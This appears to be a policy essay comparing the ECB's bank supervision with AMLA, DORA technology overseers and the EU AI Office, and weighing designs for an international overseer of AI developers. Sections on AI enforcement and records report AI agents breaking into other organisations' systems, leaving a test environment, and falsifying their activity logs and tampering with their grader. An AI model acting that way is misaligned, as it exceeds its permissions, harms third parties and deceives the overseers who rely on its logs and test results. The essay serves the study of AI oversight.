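In July 2026 Buch told the European Parliament that the evidence does not support the argument, made by banks and their supporters, that European capital demands hold back lending and put banks at a disadvantage against foreign rivals. Overall CET1 requirements were largely the same as in 2019, and banks were paying out around half of their profits. In the ECB's April 2026 survey, banks reported that funding costs and balance sheet constraints had a broadly neutral effect on their lending standards. They said they had tightened standards mainly because they were worried about the economy and less willing to take risks.

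The payouts are good evidence that banks are not short of capital. Suppose a bank earns €2 billion and distributes €1 billion. If it needs CET1 capital of 11.2% of risk-weighted assets and company loans have a risk weight of 50%, the €1 billion could have supported almost €18 billion of new loans. The survey is also persuasive, because banks did not blame capital requirements even though they have an interest in doing so.

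Neither point proves that requirements have no effect. A bank may pay dividends because the loans it could still make would earn too little on the capital they need. The German study also found that stricter treatment reduced lending to some firms, and that those firms suffered. The two sets of evidence are compatible, because the study measured what happened when supervisors became stricter with one group of banks while many banks were still rebuilding their capital, whereas Buch was describing well-capitalised banks with stable requirements. A sharp increase in requirements at a bad time could still reduce lending, though a bank failure in a recession would reduce it far more.

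The complaint about the cost of supervision is harder to settle. The ECB's fees are small, but banks probably spend more answering supervisors' questions. The ECB's reforms since 2024 are partly an admission that some of those questions were unnecessary.

### How the ECB could measure its own effect

The ECB is still developing its framework for judging whether supervision works. It also promises to monitor its reforms for efficiency, effectiveness and focus on risk (ECB, 2025). Efficiency is the easiest of these to measure, for example by counting the weeks a decision takes. Research offers limited help with effectiveness. A 2025 working paper for the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, reviewed 212 publications on the subject. *BCBS published a literature review on supervisory effectiveness*, written by one of the paper's contributors, lists the relative contribution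 of different supervisory activities among the things researchers still need to learn. The ECB therefore cannot look up whether another inspection would achieve more than another stress test.

American research suggests one way to measure the effects of supervision. Agarwal, Morais, Seru and Shue studied the ratings that supervisors gave US banks between 1998 and 2020. Because examiners rotate, different people rate the same bank over time, which let the researchers separate the examiner's strictness from the bank's condition. They found that strictness varied and affected how much capital banks held and how much they lent. Buch called the work an excellent framework for evaluating supervision.

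The ECB could do the same, because the coordinators of its joint teams change every three to five years. It could check whether a bank's score, capital and bad loans shift when a new coordinator arrives. Two ECB researchers, Bobeică and Oprică, have taken a first step by studying how supervisors adjust the scores that a formula produces. According to Buch, supervisors tend to respond in similar ways to common signals, such as rising bad loans, and their adjustments make scores more stable. This suggests that their judgement is not arbitrary, but it does not show that the adjusted scores predict trouble better than the formula's scores do.

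The ECB could also learn from its own reforms. When it changes a procedure for every bank at once, it has nothing to compare the results with. If it instead introduced the change at half of a group of similar banks, and at the rest a year later, it could see whether the first half corrected their faults sooner. Banks might object to unequal treatment, but the difference would last only a year.

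## Later European supervisors with joint teams or central powers

Since 2022, EU legislators have created three more systems in which central bodies oversee private companies across borders. The Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) in Frankfurt will supervise how some financial firms guard against money laundering. Three EU financial agencies oversee the technology companies that banks and insurers depend on. The European Commission's AI Office supervises the developers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and are built into other companies' products.

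All three systems rest on Article 114 of the treaty, which lets Parliament and the Council harmonise national laws for the single market by majority vote. The clause used to give the ECB its supervisory role required unanimity and left final decisions to the Governing Council. Article 114 gave legislators more freedom to choose who makes decisions, and they made a different choice for each of the three systems.

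### The Anti-Money Laundering Authority

When the ECB took over bank supervision in 2014, national authorities kept responsibility for anti-money-laundering supervision. The EU's Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) will take over part of this work in 2028. Following the ECB's model, joint teams will supervise a small group of firms, while national authorities supervise the rest under common standards.

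The main change is that AMLA will select firms by their risk, whereas most significant banks qualify through their size. According to A-Team Insight, a publication on financial technology, a firm must operate in at least six member states and have a high "residual" risk, the risk that remains after its own controls. Jones Day's *Direct Supervisory Powers of the New European Anti-Money Laundering Authority* (2025) puts the first group at 40 firms.

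AMLA could select a payments company with €3 billion of assets that serves eight member states, has many customers who send money to high-risk countries, and barely checks its customers' identities. However, a bank with €300 billion of assets that operates in only four member states would not be eligible, however poor its controls. A bank like ABLV, with its head office in Latvia and a subsidiary in Luxembourg, would probably stay with its national supervisor unless it did enough business in four other member states.

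AMLA (2026) published a template in May that national supervisors use to identify eligible firms. A&O Shearman's *AMLA reporting package for selection of entities for direct supervision* gives the deadlines for the data:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 15 August 2026 | Deadline for national supervisors to collect the data |
| End of September 2026 | Target for a provisional list of eligible firms |
| By 1 July 2027 | Selection begins |
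| 1 January 2028 | Planned start of direct supervision |
| Every three years | AMLA repeats the selection |

The start date depends on how quickly AMLA makes its choice, because it takes over a firm six months after publishing the list.

AMLA's reliance on national data could recreate a problem that economists identified in the ECB's system. A national supervisor that does not want to lose oversight of a firm, or to learn how bad its controls are, has little reason to look closely. AMLA has responded by drafting a common method for assessing risk, which national supervisors will use in their own work and AMLA will use to select the firms it supervises directly. Common data make it harder to hide a risky firm, although someone still has to judge whether its controls work.

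Each selected firm will have a joint supervisory team of AMLA and national staff, coordinated by an AMLA official. The law required AMLA to draft detailed standards for these teams, according to Arendt's *Regulation creating EU-wide AML/CFT authority known as AMLA*. The standards also had to cover when national supervisors must assist and what happens to a national investigation still open when AMLA takes over. AMLA has since finalised its rules on selection, transfers and cooperation, according to FinTech Global's *AMLA finalises standards ahead of direct supervision era*. The ECB had to settle many such questions with national supervisors after it started work.

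AMLA can inspect firms, issue binding decisions and impose fines. Its own Executive Board adopts these decisions, so it needs no equivalent of the non-objection procedure. The three-year cycle could disrupt supervision, because an AMLA team may lose a firm just as it has come to understand it, whereas a bank leaves ECB supervision only after a lasting change in its circumstances. However, the prospect of leaving the list might encourage firms to improve their controls.

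### Critical technology providers

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires financial firms to manage the risks of their computer systems and to keep registers of their technology suppliers. On 18 November 2025 the European Supervisory Authorities, the EU agencies for banking, insurance and securities markets, drew on these registers to name the suppliers they consider critical (ESMA, *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers*, 2025).

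The list has 19 companies. It includes Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, along with data centre operators, telecommunications companies and specialist financial technology firms, according to TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA*. PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* also names Deutsche Telekom, Oracle and SAP. The agencies considered how much the financial system depends on each company and how hard it would be to replace.

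One of the three agencies acts as Lead Overseer for each provider, assisted by a joint examination team. Under Article 40 of DORA, the team combines staff of the three agencies with staff of the authorities that supervise the provider's customers. If French banks and Dutch insurers use the same cloud provider, supervisors from both countries could examine it together, and the ECB could send someone on behalf of the large banks. A coordinator from the Lead Overseer directs the work. The team closely resembles a joint supervisory team, except that its members are chosen more for their link to the provider's customers than for their link to the provider itself.

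The Lead Overseer can demand documents, question staff and inspect premises. If a provider refuses, the overseer can impose a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for at most six months. But after the examination, the overseer can only recommend changes. The provider has 60 days to say it will follow them or explain why not, and the overseer can make a refusal public.

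This limit probably exists because DORA makes financial firms responsible for managing technology risk. A cloud company needs no financial licence, and most of its customers may be hospitals, shops or ministries. An order from a financial agency to redesign its data centres would affect all of them. EU case law also restricts how much discretion legislators can give to an agency, although AMLA's powers show that an agency can still be given the power to issue binding orders.

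Supervisors can still put pressure on a provider through its customers. As a last resort, the ECB or a national supervisor can order a bank to suspend or end its use of a service. Suppose a cloud company refuses to keep a second copy of a bank's payment records in another location. The bank's supervisor could order the bank to stop using the company, but moving to another provider might take years and could itself interrupt payments. The threat is weakest against companies that are hard to replace, and the companies on the list are of this kind.

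DORA partly solves the problem of reaching American companies. Financial firms may use a critical provider from outside the EU only if it sets up an EU subsidiary within 12 months of being designated as critical. This gives supervisors a company within their jurisdiction to deal with, though the engineers and records they need may be elsewhere. Overseers may inspect premises outside the EU only if the provider agrees and the authorities there do not object.

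### The AI Office's powers over models

The AI Office has stronger powers than the technology overseers, but no joint teams. Legally it is a function of the European Commission, and the AI Act treats every reference to the Office as a reference to the Commission, as the definition quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75* makes clear. The Act's main provisions on supervising general-purpose models are these:

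| Article | What it provides |
|---|---|
| 88 | The Commission alone supervises providers of general-purpose models |
| 89 | The AI Office monitors providers and takes complaints from companies that build on their models |
| 90 | A panel of independent scientists can warn the Office about a dangerous model |
| 91 | The Commission can request documents and information |
| 92 | The Commission can evaluate a model, itself or through independent experts |
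| 93 | The Commission can require a provider to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| 101 | The Commission can fine a provider |

Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million. The ECB can fine banks up to 10% of turnover.

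All providers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Those with the most advanced models must also assess and reduce risks of large-scale harm, such as cyberattacks or a loss of human control (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). Unlike banks, which need the ECB's approval to open, AI companies can release a model without a licence, though the Commission may object afterwards.

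The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (July 2026) allows the Commission to request an AI model's source code and its weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine how it behaves. The Commission can also ask for every level of access that the provider's employees have, and for permission to change the model's internal state during a test. It can require the provider to switch off any logging of the evaluation, because a company could otherwise see the test questions and train its model to answer them well.

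Outside experts can carry out these evaluations. The Commission must consider whether they have worked for any AI provider in at least the previous 12 months, and a provider can object to an expert it considers unsuitable. These rules protect against conflicts of interest but may leave few candidates, since many people who can evaluate advanced models have worked for the companies that make them.

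In an urgent case, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it sees a risk of serious damage and initial evidence of a breach. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must give the provider at least 21 days to respond to its preliminary findings.

### What the 2026 amendment changed

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026. It left Articles 88 to 93 and 101 unchanged but gave the AI Office new powers over AI systems, the products that companies build on models. The Office now has sole authority over a system if the same company, or another in its group, developed the underlying model. For example, the Office supervises a chatbot built by the model's developer, but national authorities still supervise a recruitment tool that an unrelated firm builds on the same model. The Office also supervises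 AI systems in very large online platforms and search engines. Exceptions include AI in products such as medical devices and some systems for the police and financial institutions.

For these systems, the AI Office can enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the limits on the judge's review are almost the same as for an ECB inspection. Both sets of limits probably come from EU competition law, under which the Commission has long inspected companies suspected of running cartels.

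The power to inspect premises does not extend to models as such. That may matter little in practice, since most leading developers also sell a chatbot or another system. The requirement that the premises be in the EU matters more, because inspectors can search an office in Dublin but not one in San Francisco. For most of the leading models, the Commission therefore depends on remote access and on the provider's wish to keep selling in Europe.

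The amendment gives national authorities a smaller role than they have in bank supervision. The AI Office can appoint their experts and investigators if the authority concerned agrees, but it has no permanent team for each company. A national authority that suspects a breach can ask the Office to act and must receive an answer within four months, but it has no vote on the decision. This arrangement avoids much of the bargaining over staff that slowed the ECB, but leaves the Office with few national staff to draw on.

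Some of the new powers are of little use for now, because the amendment postponed most rules on high-risk AI systems to December 2027 or August 2028.

### The first months of enforcement

Providers of general-purpose models had to follow the AI Act's rules from August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. In the meantime, its AI Office held technical discussions with providers. The Office still prefers to start with discussion and uses its formal powers where that is not enough, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. The ECB's joint supervisory teams also tend to begin with a recommendation, though they can draw on years of dealings with the same bank.

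The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of the most advanced models had to answer extra questions about systemic risks. By 1 September more than 30 companies had received requests, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

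In July, an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American platform for AI developers (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Anthropic also disclosed that its models had left a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. In October, the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information. Unnamed sources expect the Commission to open formal proceedings against the two companies as early as December, according to Yicai's *两家美国人工智能公司面临欧盟正式调查* (2026).

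Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. One difficulty is that the Act applies to companies that place a model on the EU market, wherever they are based, and a model that its developer is still testing in California may not be on any market. Bank supervisors rarely face this question, because they supervise a licensed bank whatever it is doing.

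The Office is also small, with 145 staff in July, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. Those two groups had just over two people for each of the 30 or so companies that received requests, whereas the joint teams for the largest and most complex banks averaged 43.6 people in 2016. The comparison is rough, because supervising a bank involves examining thousands of loans and the Office can concentrate on a few leading developers, as Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a research organisation, urged it to do.

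Most of the AI Office's safety staff have technical backgrounds, especially in cybersecurity, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, subject to the 2027 EU budget. The think tank Pour Demain wants at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The 2026 amendment entitles the Office to "adequate resources" but sets no number, and the ECB's experience with national supervisors shows that such a promise can easily fall short.

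### The four supervisors compared

| | ECB | AMLA | DORA overseers | AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Article 127(6) | Article 114 | Article 114 | Article 114 |
| Who is supervised | 112 banking groups directly | Up to 40 financial firms at first | 19 technology companies | Providers of general-purpose models and some AI systems |
| Staff | 455 ECB and about 830 national staff in joint teams around 2016 | More than 400 planned; national staff will join its teams | Staff of three agencies and other financial supervisors | 145, of whom 72 work on compliance or safety |
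| Access | Documents, interviews, inspections | Documents, interviews, inspections | Documents, interviews, inspections; outside the EU only with consent | Documents, source code and weights; inspections only for AI systems and only in the EU |
| Binding orders | Yes | Yes | Only to obtain access; otherwise recommendations | Yes, including withdrawal of a model |
| Independence from politicians | Protected by treaty | Protected by EU law; own Executive Board | Protected by EU law; boards made up mainly of national supervisors | Part of the Commission, which political appointees lead |
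| Funding | Fees from banks | EU budget and fees from financial firms | Fees from the designated companies | EU budget; can recover costs from companies that break the rules on AI systems |

### How independent is the AI Office?

The treaty forbids members of the Commission to take instructions from governments, so France could not lawfully order the AI Office to spare a French developer. The ECB has similar protection. But the AI Office answers to the Commission's members, who are politicians pursuing many aims at once, while the ECB's supervisors do not answer to such politicians.

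Some of those aims may conflict with supervision. According to the European Commission, the AI Office is also tasked with promoting AI in Europe. It has separate units for safety and for innovation. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for the Office, is in charge of "tech sovereignty". Fortune (2026) described the enforcement team as part of a strategy that combines regulation with economic ambition. The AI Act does not require the Office to separate these tasks, whereas the ECB must separate supervision from monetary policy.

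The Commission also conducts the EU's trade policy. If the AI Office wanted to withdraw an American model and Washington threatened to tax European cars in return, the commissioners would have to weigh the model's risks against jobs in car factories. Such a threat is plausible, since President Donald Trump warned in July that the EU would pay "a very big price" after the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under another law. The fine also shows that the Commission is willing to act against large American companies. There is no public evidence that political pressure has changed a decision of the AI Office, but the office has hardly had time to make decisions that would attract such pressure.

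The Commission defends its design as coherent. The preamble to the 2026 amendment states that one authority should supervise both a model and the products its developer builds on it, and that the Commission already supervises the largest online platforms. The argument has some merit because a fault in a chatbot may originate in the model. But the preamble also provides that information obtained under one of the two laws can be used under the other only if the company agrees, which removes some of the advantage. An independent agency could also provide the central supervision that the argument supports.

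There are better arguments for keeping supervision inside the Commission. It had investigators and lawyers with experience of large technology companies, and it could begin enforcement two years after the AI Act entered into force. AMLA, whose founding law also dates from 2024, will need about four years to begin direct supervision. Perhaps elected politicians should also be able to influence a decision to ban a model across 27 countries. Parliament can dismiss the whole Commission, but it cannot dismiss the ECB's supervisors over a decision it dislikes.

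A rule modelled on the ECB's non-objection procedure would keep those advantages without also giving politicians control of the technical assessment. The AI Office's specialists would propose a measure and commissioners could reject it, with the reasons on record.

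## What an international overseer of AI developers could take from the design

The AI Office can order changes to a model sold in Europe, but it cannot search a developer's offices in San Francisco. The ECB supervises a banking group across the euro area, but no authority supervises an AI developer in every country where it works. For several years researchers have proposed international bodies with such powers, and in 2026 some governments took up the idea.

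### Proposals for inspection and access

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) described four possible bodies. One, an Advanced AI Governance Organization, would write safety standards, help states apply them and perhaps check that they did. In the mildest version of these checks, states would report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. In a stricter version, the organisation would examine each state's regulation, as the International Civil Aviation Organization does for air safety. The strictest would include inspections of large data centres, partly modelled on International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspections of nuclear sites. Ho and colleagues expected agreement to become harder as the checks became more intrusive.

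A month later Robert Trager, one of Ho's co-authors, published *International governance of civilian AI* (2023) with Ben Harack and others. They proposed certifying states instead of companies. Certified states could refuse imports that depended on AI from uncertified ones, and national regulators would still supervise the companies. *Frontier AI Regulation*, also from 2023, listed powers that such a regulator might need, including site investigations, compulsory audits and the power to keep a company out of the market.

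Later proposals added stronger incentives and wider access. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would bar states without a certified regime from importing the advanced chips needed to train leading models. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would let an international technical body demand tests of models and inspect their training data. Robinson's plan (2025), reviewed in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), calls for the United States and China to begin negotiating at once so that a first version of a UN-convened agency exists by 2028.

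In September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every leading developer give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. He cited the supervisors who work inside some banks as a precedent. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, replied that the plan leaves out two features that make bank supervision work: a bank cannot stop paying a supervisor it disagrees with, and the supervisor can move from a question to a warning to an order. They would pay evaluators from a common fund and let them halt certain actions, such as releasing a model above a stated level of capability.

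Their criticism is fair, but their own example of Credit Suisse shows that a supervisor must also use the powers it has. The Swiss supervisor had broad powers and had voiced concerns about the bank for years, but it never used its strongest powers before the bank collapsed in 2023.

### Cooperation so far

Nine states and the EU already develop tests together in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026).

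The network's third joint exercise, published in July 2025, tested AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks using software tools. It covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). The EU's AI Office helped run the cybersecurity part. AISI lists participants from every member except the United States.

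Common tests are a useful start, because two institutes that test the same model differently may reach different conclusions, as national supervisors once did about bad loans. But the exercises were meant to improve testing methods, and the network cannot demand a model from a developer or order it to fix one. Its members also have their own interests to defend. In February 2026 the American institute said it would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions, according to its parent agency, NIST (2026).

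Governments disagree about going further. In September 2026, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced models and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). The United States did not join (Hallas, *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI*, 2026). President Trump told the UN that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026).

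A week later Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The White House has also taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. *Finland’s AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that in November governments and companies pledged in Paris to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents. None of these arrangements gives an outside body the power to stop a developer.

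### Which developers to cover

The ECB's best-known test is easy to apply because a bank's assets appear in its accounts. The nearest equivalent in AI is the computing power or money a developer spends on training a model, but the capability that a given amount produces changes quickly. Ho and colleagues cited estimates that the computing cost of reaching a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. If an overseer covered every model that cost more than €100 million to train, an equally capable model might cost €10 million two years later and fall below the threshold. Each time the overseer lowered the threshold to compensate, it would bring in more developers.

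An overseer could instead copy the ECB's use of several tests, any one of which is enough to bring an institution under direct supervision. It might cover a developer because of what it spends on training, because its model shows a dangerous capability, or because a state's hospitals and power companies depend on it. The capability test is circular, because the overseer must examine a model to learn whether it may supervise the developer. Smaller developers would therefore need to report some test results, and the overseer would need a power like the ECB's to take over their direct supervision.

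If a developer plans to publish a model's weights for anyone to download, the overseer would have to examine the model before its release. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that once the weights are public, there is no company for a supervisor to work inside.

### Joint teams and outside inspectors

A joint team needs members who understand the developer as well as members who are independent of it. If each team were as large as the ECB's teams for the largest banks in 2016, supervising ten AI developers would take about 440 people, six times as many as the AI Office had working on compliance and safety in July 2026. Most would have to come from national institutes, which need the same specialists for their own work.

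The institute in a developer's home state would probably know the developer best, so the overseer would depend on it for information. The home institute might then look less closely if it expected the overseer to be stricter than the institute wanted, as in the economists' model of local supervisors. Having a coordinator from another state and several foreign members on the supervisory team would make that harder. Mixed teams may in one respect be easier to form in AI than in banking, because few outsiders can read Greek loan files, while AI specialists everywhere use much the same programming languages and tests.

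Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, according to Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Evaluators who spend months with a developer's staff can notice problems that a short visit would miss, but they may come to share the staff's assumptions. The ECB sends separate inspectors to guard against this, and an AI overseer would need them too. It could charge developers a compulsory fee, as the ECB charges banks, so that none could punish an unwelcome report by cancelling a contract.

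### Access to models and records

An international team would need at least the access to models that EU rules already give the Commission. It would also need to know whether the developer had declared all its models. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes two checks that together resemble an on-site bank inspection. Inspectors can count the chips in a data centre, and they can rerun a declared task to see whether it ran as the developer stated.

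For example, a developer might declare that it trained a model on 10,000 chips for 30 days, which is 7.2 million chip-hours. If inspectors find 12,000 chips in the building, they have to account for up to another 1.44 million chip-hours. The extra 2,000 chips may have been idle, served customers, or trained a second model. The inspectors would ask for records of what the chips did and repeat a sample of the work.

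Records are useful only if the AI systems under examination cannot alter them, so a separate system has to keep the logs. In the 2026 incident at OpenAI, agents falsified their own activity logs and tampered with the program that graded them, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. Engineers had noticed some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May but understood its significance only after an audit in July. An overseer that waited for finished reports would have learned of the danger even later, so its team would need to see warnings as they arrived.

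The overseer's files would also need legal protection. A new treaty could give them the same immunity as the ECB's archives, but the Slovenian search showed that police may read the documents before a court upholds that immunity. The overseer would be safer still if it did not hold the most valuable material. Its inspectors could test a model on the developer's own machines and leave the weights there.

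### Adopting decisions and answering for them

An AI overseer could use a version of the ECB's non-objection procedure. The overseer's specialists would draft an order, and a council of member states would have ten working days to block it. If one objection were enough, a developer's home state could block the order by itself, but if a majority of a 21-member council had to object, the home state would need to persuade ten others. Small states would welcome a majority rule, but the United States and China, where many of the leading developers are based, would be unlikely to accept it.

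Ten days may also be too long if AI agents are already breaking into other companies' systems. In urgent cases, the ECB can act before hearing the bank. An AI team could likewise order a pause of a few days before hearing the developer. The pause would lapse unless the overseer confirmed it after a hearing.

No elected world parliament exists to question the overseer, so member states could form a committee of members of their national parliaments, with the right to question the overseer's head in public and to reject a candidate for the post. The overseer would also need to publish its drafts, and the committee would need its own legal advice. The European Parliament had both in the one clear case where it changed the ECB's conduct.

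Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest disclosing more about decisions on frontier AI by telling the public who was responsible for each decision, whether anyone challenged it and what happened afterwards. The evidence would stay with the supervisor. An overseer could publish its own decisions in this form and release more of its reasoning after a fixed delay.

### A developer in three places

Imagine a developer with its head office in state A, data centres in state B and customers everywhere. Its newest model can break into well-defended company networks without help. The overseer wants to delay the release by three months until the safeguards work.

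The team's coordinator would come from neither A nor B. A's institute would supply people who know the company and its managers, and B's would supply people who know the data centres. The overseer would add its own specialists and a few from states with many users. A separate inspection team would check the results.

| Party | What it could refuse | What it could do to enforce the delay |
|---|---|---|
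| The developer | Access to weights, staff and records | Postpone the release |
| State A | Entry to the head office, and the sharing of anything it considers a state secret | Fine the company or forbid the release |
| State B | Entry to the data centres | Order the data centres to stop running the model |
| The data centres' owner, if it is another company | Access to its machines | End its contract with the developer |
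| States with users | The release of their own staff to the team | Ban sales and block the service |

In the euro area, a bank's home state could not lawfully refuse the ECB access. An international overseer of AI developers would depend on the consent of A and B unless both had accepted its authority in advance.

If A refused to enforce the order, B could stop the model from running in its territory. But the developer might already have copied the weights to a data centre elsewhere, which is easier than moving a bank's borrowers and buildings.

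States with users could threaten to exclude the company. Say it has sales of €20 billion a year, obeying the order to delay its model would cost it €1.5 billion, and the states that support the order would ban its products for a year if it refused. The ban would cost it €6 billion if those states account for 30% of its sales, but only €1 billion if they account for 5%. The threat works only if their share is above 7.5%, the point at which the ban would cost more than the delay. The real threshold would vary, since a ban would also damage the company's reputation, but A might retaliate on its behalf, and the banning states would lose a service their own companies use.

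A sales ban is no threat to a developer that uses a model only internally. The agents in the OpenAI incident, for example, were running in the company's own training and tests. The overseer would have little influence over unreleased models without A and B.

### What the ECB had and a worldwide body would lack

| Condition | What it did for the ECB | The position in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | A clause from the Maastricht negotiations let governments transfer supervision without a new treaty | States would have to negotiate and ratify a new one |
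| Common court | Its rulings bound the banks, the states and the ECB | No court has authority over all the developers and their home states |
| Shared rules | EU law already set capital requirements | States have different laws and no agreed measure of a safe model |
| Common currency | One country's banking trouble threatened the others, and leaving would have been very costly | AI can do harm across borders, but a state can stay outside an agreement cheaply |
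| Crisis | Spain's borrowing costs forced a decision in June 2012 | The incidents of 2026 did little damage, and governments drew different conclusions |

Worldwide, banking has only the Basel Committee, where authorities from 28 jurisdictions agree on standards but leave supervision largely to individual states. Governments did not create a worldwide bank supervisor even after the 2008 crisis spread across the Atlantic within days. They may be even less willing to give up supervision of AI developers that they consider vital to national security.

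Some of these conditions may matter less than others. Bulgaria came under ECB supervision while it still had its own currency. In 1987, as Rosenbacke and colleagues note, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors into missile sites, though they had no common court or currency. But each side had something to gain from inspecting the other, and missiles are easier to count than dangerous AI capabilities are to measure.

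The consent of the developers' home states is the hardest condition to replace. A serious AI accident might persuade them to consent, as Spain's banking crisis changed Germany's position, but it could also make them more protective of their own developers.

### Smaller clubs, chips and voluntary beginnings

Some advocates of international oversight would respond to these obstacles by starting with a small club of like-minded states. Ho and colleagues thought a club would decide more easily but might find it harder to bring in other countries later. A club without the United States could test models sold in its markets and coordinate bans, but it would have power over training only within its own borders.

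A club of states overseeing AI developers could copy the ECB's "close cooperation" arrangement with states outside the euro and give its orders through national authorities. States would then not have to let an international body give orders directly to their companies, but the arrangement would still fail if a developer's home state stayed out.

Making access to chips or markets conditional on membership could give states more reason to join. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands already restrict sales of some chips and chipmaking equipment to China. An agreement to supply advanced chips only to states with certified regulation would give importing countries a strong incentive to join, but would put little pressure on the states that control the supply. The incentive would also weaken as developers learned to train capable models with fewer chips. Import bans do not depend on the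 chip suppliers, but they would hurt domestic companies that rely on the banned products.

A third answer is to begin without binding orders. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020) proposed an organisation that would start as a forum for debate and gain powers as support for it grew. Rosenbacke and colleagues give a banking precedent. Before the United States had a central bank, New York's clearing house examined its member banks when rumours spread, published its findings and expelled those that failed. This work was later done under statute.

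European experience is less encouraging. Before the SSM, supervisors cooperated without binding powers and missed problems at banks that soon failed. The clearing house could at least expel a member, which was a serious threat because banks needed its services. A voluntary AI body would need a comparable sanction, such as withdrawing a certificate that large customers or insurers require. Otherwise, a developer could leave as soon as the evaluators found something serious.

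### Misuse by the overseer and its members

An inspector who leaks a bank's file may reveal which of its loans are bad, but an inspector who copies a model's weights takes the product itself, and whoever receives the weights can remove the developer's safeguards. An overseer with access to several leading models would also be an attractive target for hackers.

Member states may be more dangerous than dishonest employees, because they have intelligence services and AI companies. A state could use an inspection to learn how a model finds weaknesses in software, and use that method to attack others. It could also pass a foreign developer's training methods to a domestic one, or press the overseer to delay a rival's release. Ho and colleagues expected the fear of exposing state secrets to keep some states out of strict agreements, and thought security rules could only partly ease it.

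Testing on the developer's machines reduces the risk of theft. Ho and colleagues also suggest automated monitoring, in which software checks a large training run without exposing its secrets. The software could report only whether the run had stayed within the agreed limits, though inspectors would still need to trust the software.

The need-to-know rule that separates the ECB's supervision from its monetary policy offers another safeguard, but staff on both sides work for the ECB, which can discipline them. National members of an AI team would return to governments that might want to know what they had seen. The treaty would have to forbid governments from asking. The team could also keep a rival state's staff away from model weights and security findings, though it would lose some expertise.

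An AI overseer would also need conflict-of-interest rules like the ECB's. But long bans on later employment could deter the specialists it most needs, since few other employers can use their skills.

Emergencies are harder to provide for. The 2025 draft treaty denies member states access to models they did not train unless the owner agrees, but it lets the technical body share detailed information with states or the public if its director-general thinks this may be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction. An exception like this is sensible because withholding a warning could be disastrous, but it relies heavily on one official's judgement. The rules could require a second official to approve each release, and the overseer could later disclose what kinds of information it had shared and with whom.

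The Commission may require a developer to switch off its logs during an evaluation to protect the test, but the developer then has no record of whether an inspector misused the model. An independent review board could keep a sealed record and open it only if someone complained.

With these safeguards, the risk is probably acceptable among states that already share sensitive information. The United States and China would each assume that the other's inspectors worked for intelligence services. An agreement between them would do better to start with checks that reveal less, such as counting chips, and leave access to the models until later.
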